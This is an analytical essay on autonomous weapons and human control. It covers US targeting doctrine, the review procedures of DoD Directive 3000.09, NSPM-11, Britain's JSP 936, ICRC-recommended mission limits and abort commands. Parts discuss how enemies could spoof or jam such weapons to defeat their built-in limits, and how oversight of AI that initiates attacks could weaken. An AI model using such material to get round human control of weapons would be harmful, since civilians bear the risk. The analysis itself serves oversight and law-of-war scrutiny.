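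A target can belong to both categories. The doctrine's example is a ballistic missile site where estimated collateral damage exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. The threat is a reason to let someone close to the scene decide quickly, but the likely harm to civilians is a reason to ask Washington. There is no formula for weighing the two. In a major war the commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call for slower, more careful coordination.

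### The same strike with an autonomous weapon

Suppose the air force instead sends a loitering munition that searches the valley for three hours and attacks any launcher that matches its stored profile. Nearly everyone in the chain still has a job, but several of them now have to decide something different.

| Step | Piloted aircraft | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Political leaders and the joint force commander set it | The same people set it |
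| Target | The commander approves an attack on one known launcher | The commander approves attacks on a type of launcher within an area |
| No-strike list | Staff check it against the launcher's actual position | Staff check it against the whole search area before launch |
| Collateral damage | Staff estimate it for the spot where the launcher is | Staff estimate it for all the places where a launcher might be |
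| Legal advice | A lawyer advises on this attack | A lawyer advises on every attack the weapon might make |
| Approval | The holder of engagement authority decides once the staff have found the launcher | The holder of engagement authority decides before anyone has found it |
| Identification and firing | Crew and controllers decide, and can still stop | Software decides |
| Assessment | Analysts examine the damage | Analysts must also establish what the weapon attacked |

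In the right-hand column, the people who decide on the attack don't set its time or place, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out.

The difference therefore starts long before launch. Here, intelligence agencies can vet only a description, rather than a particular vehicle, and ask what else in the valley might fit it. The collateral damage estimate is also less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that such estimates hold for particular conditions and that small variations can upset them, and conditions vary a lot during a three-hour search of a populated valley.

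Engagement authority also becomes harder to apply. If a drone finds the launcher in a village, the staff see the restriction and ask headquarters. The munition attacks without that check, so unless someone has programmed it to stay away from the villages, the officer who approves the launch is also approving an attack on a launcher parked in a main street, which that officer may have no authority to approve. Either the approval must come from a level of command that could authorise the most sensitive attack the weapon might make, or the search area must exclude the villages.

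### Is control spread over the whole process?

Ekelhof argues that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses far too much on the moment of firing. People select targets during target development, before any weapon is launched, and at each phase someone can object or impose a condition. She cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just the aircraft. In a shorter piece for the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), she adds that the rival formulas for human control have much in common.

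Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, thinks that states may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow targeting steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to use the weapon, given the conditions at the time. The Dutch government has taken a similar position, requiring meaningful human control "in the deployment of autonomous weapon systems". Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this leaves the weapon without human restraint once it is deployed, which they call "deeply problematic" when civilians are present.

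People at the early stages cannot judge facts that don't exist yet. In one of Ekelhof's examples, insurgents use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they may have moved out and local people may have returned. In that case, an attack that a board had approved on good evidence would have become unlawful before anyone carried it out. American doctrine allows for this by requiring the staff to validate a target again during execution and requiring identification to continue throughout the attack.

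Ekelhof does not claim that these limits are enough, and she warns that careless use of autonomous technology could lead to "an unacceptable loss of human control". She is at least as worried about software that does not fire weapons. Her article reports that American analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the material their drones collected, so the Pentagon turned to software to sort the video. A program that decides which footage an analyst sees can influence which launchers get a target file. If a human pilot then attacks one of them, the piloted column of the table will show no problem, even though software may have influenced the choice of target.

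Ekelhof is right about where control is exercised, but control at one stage can't always make up for its absence at another. Early control works best where little can change between approval and attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, with civilians mostly absent, and expects their use to spread to more kinds of targets and places. Amoroso and Tamburrini also accept that milder forms of control may be adequate for some defensive weapons. In the valley, early decisions can settle what kind of vehicle to attack and how much risk to accept, but they can't establish whether a bus has just stopped beside the target.

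### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The passage in the April revision about AI initiating actions while humans monitor it is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The main reason given is speed. Future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg story that NDTV carried.

In the process described above, an attack waits until a person approves it, so it is delayed if the responsible officer is busy or unsure. If AI initiates the attack and the officer only monitors it, the attack goes ahead unless the officer intervenes, even if that officer is too busy or unsure to make a decision.

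The revised text also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", though the doctrine doesn't supply any. It says forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on automation adds that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects, timing, and compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use.

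Besides discussing the removal of people from the decision, the chapter foresees software that compares data from several sensors to check that they agree. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps, which could catch a school that the staff had failed to put on the no-strike list. The revision, which includes new material on reducing civilian harm, came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. It is unclear whether the Iran war influenced the text, which the Joint Staff described as the product of a process lasting several years.

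The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that it "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision". Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said on the same day that a planned network of AI agents would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. Neither statement contradicts the new chapter, which is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to field anything. But it is unclear from either statement in what sense a commander would be in charge of an action that software had initiated.

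### What NSPM-11 asks of commanders

The June memorandum relies heavily on the chain of command. The White House fact sheet released with it, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a chain that runs from the American people through the President to the soldier. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that this places accountability for AI inside the military, whereas others might have given outside regulators a role.

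Under the US National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI, commanders at every level "shall remain responsible and accountable", and their accountability must keep pace with what AI can do. The obligations this refers to are those in the same paragraph, which forbid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance and protect civil liberties and privacy, but do not include distinction or proportionality. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" even to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does not cancel commanders' duties in an attack, which come from humanitarian law and from military orders and doctrine.

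The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An AI that initiates actions while a person monitors it could meet that definition, because the published text does not require a person to approve an attack. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may set stricter requirements.

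The part of the memorandum closest to autonomous weapons is the order to rewrite the Directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't explain how a system would do that. A sensible minimum would be that a weapon may attack only what the officer who launched it had authority to attack. The munition in the valley would then have to stay out of the villages unless headquarters had agreed.

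## Testing, legal review and approval before a weapon is fielded

An officer who sends a munition to search a valley for missile launchers has to rely on other people's judgment of what it will do there. Engineers have tested the seeker, lawyers have reviewed the design, and for some weapons senior officials have given their approval. If any of them did their job badly, even a careful officer can make a bad decision.

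### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins while the state is studying or developing the weapon and also covers weapons bought from abroad. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but few have shown that they carry out these reviews regularly.

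Each state decides who reviews its weapons, and no international body checks the results. The reviewers are usually lawyers from the armed forces or the defence ministry, advised by engineers and sometimes doctors. They first look for a treaty that bans the weapon outright, such as the one banning blinding lasers. If there is none, they consider whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can aim it at a military target at all.

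A rifle passes legal review easily because the person who fires it chooses the target, so the lawyers don't have to predict whom it will hit. With an autonomous weapon, part of that choice is built into the weapon under review. The lawyers need to know how often its seeker mistakes a lorry for a launcher, and in what surroundings. They depend on tests for this information, so their opinion can be no more reliable than the tests.

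The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of Pentagon policy. Under the Directive, the heads of the armed services and defence agencies must have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they plan to buy or modify. The Pentagon's General Counsel also takes part when a weapon needs approval from senior officials.

Software makes this kind of review harder because it can change after the lawyers have finished. Artillery shells made next year will behave much like this year's, but if a manufacturer retrains a seeker on new pictures so that it recognises launchers under camouflage nets, the new version may also attack more lorries under tarpaulins. Nobody can find that out by reading the code, because the behaviour comes from the pictures. Troops might wait months for a fix if lawyers had to review every update from the beginning, but with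 no review of updates, the approval would soon apply only to an outdated version of the weapon.

The Directive deals with changes to a weapon mainly through further testing. After a weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not affected critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of how a weapon's operation could change and require new testing. Senior officials review the weapon again only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. The Directive sets no threshold for "substantially", so many small updates could add up to a different weapon without any of them requiring a new approval.

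The department also requires tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but it means that somebody can always alter an approved weapon quickly. A separate Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. This review should catch bad code, but a programmer may find no fault in the code of an update that makes the seeker worse at recognising lorries.

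### The Directive's procedure in order

As of 4 December 2026, no published rewrite of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) was known, so its procedure is still the one the public can examine. Congress may learn of a rewrite before the public does, because the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

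The process starts with testing, which applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department acquires them. Testers check that the hardware and software meet their specification, and then that the weapon works in realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to jam, deceive or hack it. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the weapon does that nobody designed it to do.

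The Directive does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It requires developers to minimise failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Some tolerance is reasonable, because the only way to rule out hitting the wrong target is never to fire. But officials decide what counts as acceptable, and one of them, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

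Most autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The first comes before formal development, when a programme moves from trying out technology to engineering a product. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

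The second approval comes before fielding. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief, and the other two officials sign again. This time they need completed tests in realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a system for detecting when the surroundings or the incoming data have changed enough to cause failures. "Fielding" means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the department cannot skip this approval by calling a combat mission an experiment.

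Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and fire only at equipment
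- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

Before development and again before fielding, someone must record in writing that an exemption applies. The Directive does not require the three senior officials to check that record. A working group of officials, military staff and lawyers can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service or agency concerned asks.

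In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The Directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers the senior approvals and everything those officials must verify, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply. The Congressional Research Service notes that a recent defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

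### Three invented weapons

The first is a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on one armoured vehicle, which a soldier has marked on a screen. It is semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the senior reviews. Two years later the manufacturer offers an update that lets the missile attack any vehicle of the same model if it loses the first. The update leaves the missile's appearance and warhead unchanged but adds an autonomous mode, so the new version needs both senior reviews, even if the army tells its soldiers to leave that mode switched off. The Directive's timetable fits such an update poorly, because "formal development" usually begins after a preliminary design review, and a software team might never hold one.

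The second is a gun on an uncrewed supply boat. It shoots at drones that approach the boat, while an operator ashore watches and can stop it. The gun needs no senior review because the third exemption applies. The conditions are looser than for the same gun on a crewed ship, which is exempt only for local defence against sudden or massed attacks. One might have expected the opposite, since the ship's gun protects sailors rather than cargo. The Directive's word for equipment, "materiel", could well cover a speedboat with people in it. But a commander who wants to send the boat out to hunt other vessels needs the senior officials' approval first, because the boat would no longer be defending itself.

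A munition that searches a stretch of desert for two hours and dives on any howitzer it recognises needs both reviews, because it selects its own targets, is not defending anything, and kills. If the department bought it ready-made, the review before fielding would probably be enough, because the Directive requires both when the department develops a weapon and then fields it. Suppose officials approve the munition for the desert, and a year later a commander wants to use it over farmland full of tractors and irrigation pipes. The old approval would no longer cover it, because the surroundings differ substantially.

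### What outsiders know about the reviews

The Pentagon discloses very little about how these reviews work. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The old text may have deterred people. Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and that the revision was meant to clarify its purpose.

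Since then the department has declined to name any weapon that has gone through the process. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process "with regard to any particular weapon system". The law requires that Congress receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. No review has been published, so neither the department nor its critics can show the public how demanding the process is.

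### How Britain does it

Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review the legality of each new weapon. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews. In November 2024 the ministry added an internal rulebook, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It makes senior officers responsible for AI in their part of the ministry and requires higher-level approval for riskier projects.

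Britain's JSP 936 applies to AI, whereas the American Directive applies to autonomy in weapons. A munition that homes on radar signals without any AI would fall outside JSP 936, leaving the legal review as the main check, but in the United States it would need both senior approvals. A standalone program that ranks targets for an officer would fall under JSP 936, but the Directive seems to exclude it. The British approach covers more of the software that influences an attack, while the American one specifies more precisely who must approve a weapon and when.

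Britain's legal review would also be harder for a government to drop than the American one, because a treaty requires it and a minister cannot waive that obligation when a weapon is urgent. The American review rests on the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite.

### Friendly fire and the ten AI projects

A week after President Trump ordered the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions (Gallego, 2026). He first asked how the new Directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from tricking a weapon into hitting American troops or civilians. He argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident. His other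 questions covered the protection of civilians, what allies had been told, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff to study civilian harm.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to reporters about a week after sending the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys.

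In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos writes that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat. Testers can take the episode as a warning against easy trials, because a seeker tested only on clear pictures of enemy vehicles has not had to deal with sources that all agree and are all wrong.

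The best recent evidence on whether Pentagon teams follow their own safety guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. On 14 October 2026 it published a study of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department. The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the results of its survey of one official from each:

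| What the officials reported | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some projects were at an early stage. Finding risks is part of the job, so the four who had identified none may be more worrying than the six who had identified some. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse. If any of those three projects becomes an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the reviewing officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring system exists.

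The GAO's sample of ten projects is too small to describe the whole department, but its staffing figures don't depend on that sample. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendations to fix the understaffing and clarify the responsible office's duties, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

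### Whether to review faster

Hegseth has chosen speed. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, his memo of 28 September 2026 instructs officials to treat any delay in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* lists the main terms:

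- Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share the result across the department.
- The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.
- Anyone who refuses a request must record why. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies Hegseth's office.

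Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. In it, he told officials to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrected version also removed a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular Pentagon lawyer.

Much of this is sensible. Sharing a finished legal review saves time without reducing safety. Ten days may be enough for a jammer of a familiar type, and many counter-drone weapons would be exempt from the Directive's senior reviews anyway. The treatment of refusals is more troubling, because an official who refuses approval must explain the decision and have it recorded as a risk, while the published terms mention no similar record for hasty approvals.

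Troops without a working jammer can die while the paperwork for one is pending. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, compared with the eight to ten million that Ukraine expects to build this year.

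But Michael blamed the shortage on a failure of planning: "we just didn't imagine it". If nobody had completed a senior review before 2023, the reviews can hardly have delayed many weapons by then, though fear of them may have discouraged some projects. For counter-drone equipment, slow approvals for radio frequencies and network access seem a likelier cause of delay, and the memo tries to shorten those too. Where reviews are slow because there are too few reviewers, the Pentagon could hire more.

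A hurried review is more dangerous when a mistake can spread further. When a jammer over a base fails, the operators usually find out soon and can switch it off. A fault in the howitzer-hunting munition is present in every copy, and a commander may launch dozens before anyone has examined the first wreck. A short review deadline is therefore easier to defend for the jammer, and a waiver for the munition would be easier to defend if it expired after a few weeks and applied only to a named area.

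The Pentagon's plans for its new Autonomous Warfare Command will make this distinction harder to maintain. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In October, the two officials setting it up wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in quantity (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat reveals faults that a test range misses, but under the 2023 text, a weapon that needs senior approval must have it before its first combat mission unless the Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver.

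## Limits set for each mission

Approval to field a weapon leaves most of each mission undecided. Officials may have approved a howitzer-hunting munition for the desert, but the officer who launches it still has to choose which stretch of desert it searches, for how long, and how many howitzers it may attack. Those choices are often most of the control the officer has over an autonomous weapon.

Lawyers disagree about whether one launch that leads to five strikes is one attack or five. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, the officer must judge all five strikes before launch, which nobody could do for a mission with no limits.

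### What each limit does and what it costs

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) covers limits on the weapon, its surroundings, and what the operator can still do after launch. It draws on a workshop that SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, held with the ICRC.

Restricting the type of target makes the weapon less likely to attack civilians or civilian objects. In the ICRC's comparison, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that detects one type of enemy submarine by sound. A weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers is much more dangerous, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks. Excluding such trucks has a military disadvantage, because those used by soldiers may be carrying the enemy's ammunition. The risk to civilians also depends on how narrowly the stored profile describes the target. A very narrow profile rarely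 matches a farm lorry, but it may also miss a real launcher under a camouflage net.

A smaller search area contains fewer civilian objects, and the staff can check it more thoroughly before launch. But enemy launchers move, and the weapon cannot attack one parked just outside the boundary until somebody approves another mission.

Limiting a mission's duration keeps the officer's information from going out of date. SIPRI notes that an autonomous weapon may strike hours, days or even months after activation. But a short mission makes a loitering munition less useful, because much of its value comes from being able to wait for a target. If a radar crew knows that the munition can stay for only thirty minutes, they can switch the radar off until it leaves.

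A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed. The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a precedent. It exempts certain weapons from its ban if they contain fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and attack a single object and to destroy or deactivate itself. A cap also makes proportionality easier to judge. The ICRC would let a commander consider the military advantage of several strikes together if they serve one goal, such as destroying an air defence system, but unrelated strikes each need their own assessment. The drawback is that a cap can end an attack too early, for example when the munitions stop after hitting two of six howitzers and the other four keep firing.

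Keeping civilians out of the area removes most of the danger, if the attacker can do it. Navies and air forces can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, troops can put up fences and warning signs, but these failed to protect civilians from landmines, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Guarding a zone also takes troops, and warnings may reveal to the enemy where the weapon is operating. SIPRI adds that the attacker still has a duty to judge each attack, since a shepherd who ignores the signs is still a civilian.

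Finally, someone must decide what the weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. It can stop attacking, fly back or destroy itself, any of which prevents it from continuing to search for targets after circumstances have changed. A 1907 convention already required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. However, an enemy can stop a weapon with such a safeguard by jamming its link, which is one reason armies want weapons that keep working without one.

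### Limits in the machine and limits in orders

Some of these limits can be built into the weapon's hardware or software, and others exist only as instructions to the people using it, but most need both.

| Limit | What the machine can enforce | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | It attacks only what matches its profile | Loading the right profile |
| Area | It turns back at set coordinates | Drawing the boundary in the right place |
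| Duration | A timer ends the search | Choosing a time for which the information will stay valid |
| Number of attacks | It carries one warhead, or counts its shots | Limiting how many weapons the unit launches |
| Absence of civilians | It avoids places on a stored no-strike list | Warnings, barriers, patrols and an up-to-date list |
| Lost link | It stops, returns or destroys itself | Selecting one of these before launch |

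A timer works even if the crew are exhausted or have misread their orders. But a machine can enforce a limit only through what it can measure. If the enemy transmits false satellite signals, a munition may calculate that it is inside its boundary when it is actually over the next valley.

A commander can use orders to set limits based on things no sensor detects, such as a ban on launches on market day, but an order fails if the night shift never hears about it. An army should therefore build into the weapon the limits it can measure, and use orders only for the rest. In the ICRC's view, however, a self-deactivation mechanism, which is one such built-in limit, does not by itself fulfil the legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

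### Estimating wrongful attacks

A simple formula shows how area and time combine:

**E = r × A × T × p**

E is the expected number of wrongful attacks, meaning attacks on civilian objects that the weapon mistakes for its target. Civilian objects resembling the target appear at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour. A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the weapon falsely matches any one of those objects to its target profile.

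Suppose several munitions search farmland for missile launchers, and civilian lorries sometimes look similar. All the numbers here are invented.

| Mission | r | A | T | p | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short search of a small area | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Long search of a large area | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Short search, with refugees on the road | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 |
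| Short search, with lorries the enemy has disguised | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first mission the munitions come across one similar lorry on average, and they have a 2 per cent chance of attacking it. In the second they come across 120, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 120 times as high, although the weapon is the same. A commander can therefore learn little about the danger of a particular mission from a test report that gives only p.

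The formula assumes that lorries appear at a steady rate throughout the area, that the munitions examine each one once, and that a mistake about one lorry does not raise the chance of a mistake about the next. It also assumes that there are enough munitions to attack everything they match. A single munition with one warhead could not average 2.4 wrongful attacks on the long mission. The chance that at least one lorry would match is about 91 per cent, so a lone munition would average at most 0.91 wrongful attacks, and fewer if it found a real launcher first. The formula does not count civilians standing near a real launcher.

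The assumption about separate mistakes is the least realistic, because every copy of a munition runs the same software. Low sun might, for example, confuse the seeker on 2 per cent of days, so that it mistakes every lorry for a launcher on those days and makes no mistakes on others. Averaged over a year, p is still 0.02 and the long mission still has an expected 2.4 wrongful attacks. But on most days the munitions would attack no lorries, and on a bad day they would attack about 120, if there were enough munitions. Ten test flights on different days would have roughly an 82 per cent chance of missing the fault. A cap on the number of attacks is most useful in this case, because four single-warhead munitions can destroy at most four lorries, even if the seeker misidentifies every lorry it sees.

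An enemy can also change p deliberately. In the last row of the table, the enemy has fitted civilian lorries with metal frames that make them look like launchers to the seeker, and the short mission becomes 45 times more dangerous. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. A p measured on a test range is therefore probably too low, unless the testers tried hard to fool the weapon.

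### The Red Cross's recommended limits

Armed forces already observe many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they choose mostly military targets away from civilians, fix many autonomous weapons in place, and have a person supervise almost all of them. But the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated edition of the 2025 paper, warns of a trend towards looser limits on where armies use these weapons and what they target.

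Besides its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the organisation wants a treaty to prohibit those whose effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. That would probably include many whose software goes on learning after launch. For the rest, it recommends the following limits:

- targets that are military objectives by nature only
- limited duration and area
- a limited scale of use, including the number of attacks
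- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- as far as feasible, a person who can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, or otherwise an effective way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

The list has become stricter. In 2021 the ICRC gave military objectives by nature and the absence of civilians as examples, but the current text requires both. The text still sets no numerical limits on duration, area or number of attacks. Anews reports that states have yet to decide whether the instrument that the CCW's expert group outlined in 2026 will be binding.

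The main argument for excluding weapons that target people is that a person's legal status can change quickly, and sensors can detect little of that change. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He is still protected from attack if he means to sell them for his own profit, but he loses that protection while he is taking them to the enemy, and the two thefts may look identical from the air.

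Surrender is just as hard to recognise. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle makes much the same movements as one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada take it to mean a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise these signs could leave no survivors, and that using it might violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

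Neither artillery nor an autonomous munition can recognise a surrender, but a gun crew can stop firing when the fighting ends, while a munition that targets people may still find the wounded afterwards, one at a time. A more awkward problem for the ICRC is that military vehicles have people in them. A tank crew climbing out with their hands up are also protected, but a weapon that detects only the tank may still attack. Restricting weapons to objects therefore reduces this danger but does not eliminate it.

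The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that Laurent Gisel, head of the arms unit in the ICRC's legal department, told Le Monde that missile defences on warships have worked on their own for decades, far from civilians, and comply with the law of war.

### Open sea and moving fronts

A military planner could object that fixed limits suit neither the open sea nor a front line that keeps moving.

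A treaty that set the same maximum search area on land and at sea would make little sense. At sea, a limit of ten square kilometres would make a weapon almost useless, because a warship sailing at 20 knots could cross that area in about five minutes. The limit might also be stricter than necessary. Suppose that, far from the shipping lanes, only 0.00001 civilian ships resembling the target appear per square kilometre per hour, another invented figure. A weapon with the same p as before could then search 10,000 square kilometres for a whole day with an expected 0.048 wrongful attacks, which is far closer to the figure for the short mission over farmland than to the figure for the long one.

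On a moving front, an area set in the morning may contain no enemy forces by noon, or may contain friendly troops. Commanders want to be able to move its boundary without waiting for a new approval. The U.S. Department of Defense Directive leaves room for this because it ties limits on time and area to what commanders and operators intend and sets no figures.

The objection is a good argument against fixed numbers, but the ICRC proposes none. It is stronger against the rule that civilians must be absent, because few large areas of sea are completely empty of civilians. Applied strictly, that rule would forbid the day-long search even though the search's estimated risk is low. A limit on the expected number of wrongful attacks would work better at sea, if there were good evidence for r and p.

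It is much weaker on land. When a front collapses, refugees may fill the roads within an hour, and even a short search of a small area then becomes dangerous, as the third row of the table shows. A commander who cannot tell who will be in the area has reason to choose shorter flights, fresh checks before each one, or a different weapon. Those take more munitions and staff, which are hard to spare in a retreat.

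### When an abort command works

Humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be disproportionate. An abort command works only if the operator can find out that something is wrong, the command reaches the weapon, and the weapon can still break off the attack.

A munition circling a valley with a clear video link can meet all three conditions. Suppose it signals its choice of target 20 seconds before impact. The picture takes two seconds to arrive, the operator needs six to notice a bus beside the launcher, and the command takes another two to reach the munition. That leaves ten seconds for the munition to turn away.

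If the warning comes later, the operator has no time to spare. *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. These drones are not autonomous on that basis if a pilot chose the target, but they show how short the final approach can be. At an assumed 50 metres per second it lasts ten seconds, and the same sequence of picture, decision and command would take all ten. SIPRI notes that the delay between a decision and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the link. A fast link does not help an operator who sees only a symbol on a radar screen, because the bus may not appear there.

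Jamming blocks the abort command, so the outcome depends on what the weapon does without a signal. If the weapon needs regular permission to continue, it stops when the link is lost, but if it continues until told to stop, nobody can stop it any longer. A commander might compromise by letting it search for five more minutes in a smaller area that the staff have already checked.

For weapons that users cannot stop remotely, the ICRC wants a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism and a separate backup that deactivates the weapon when it no longer serves its purpose. These mechanisms end a mission that has gone on too long, but they cannot save a bus targeted by mistake, because a timer doesn't detect mistakes. A munition that self-destructs over a village may also injure people below.

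The ICRC also thinks the attacker's choice of weapon should depend partly on whether someone could intervene during the attack. If a crew could feasibly destroy the launcher with a piloted drone, and the pilot could stop the attack when the bus arrived, the law may require them to use that drone.

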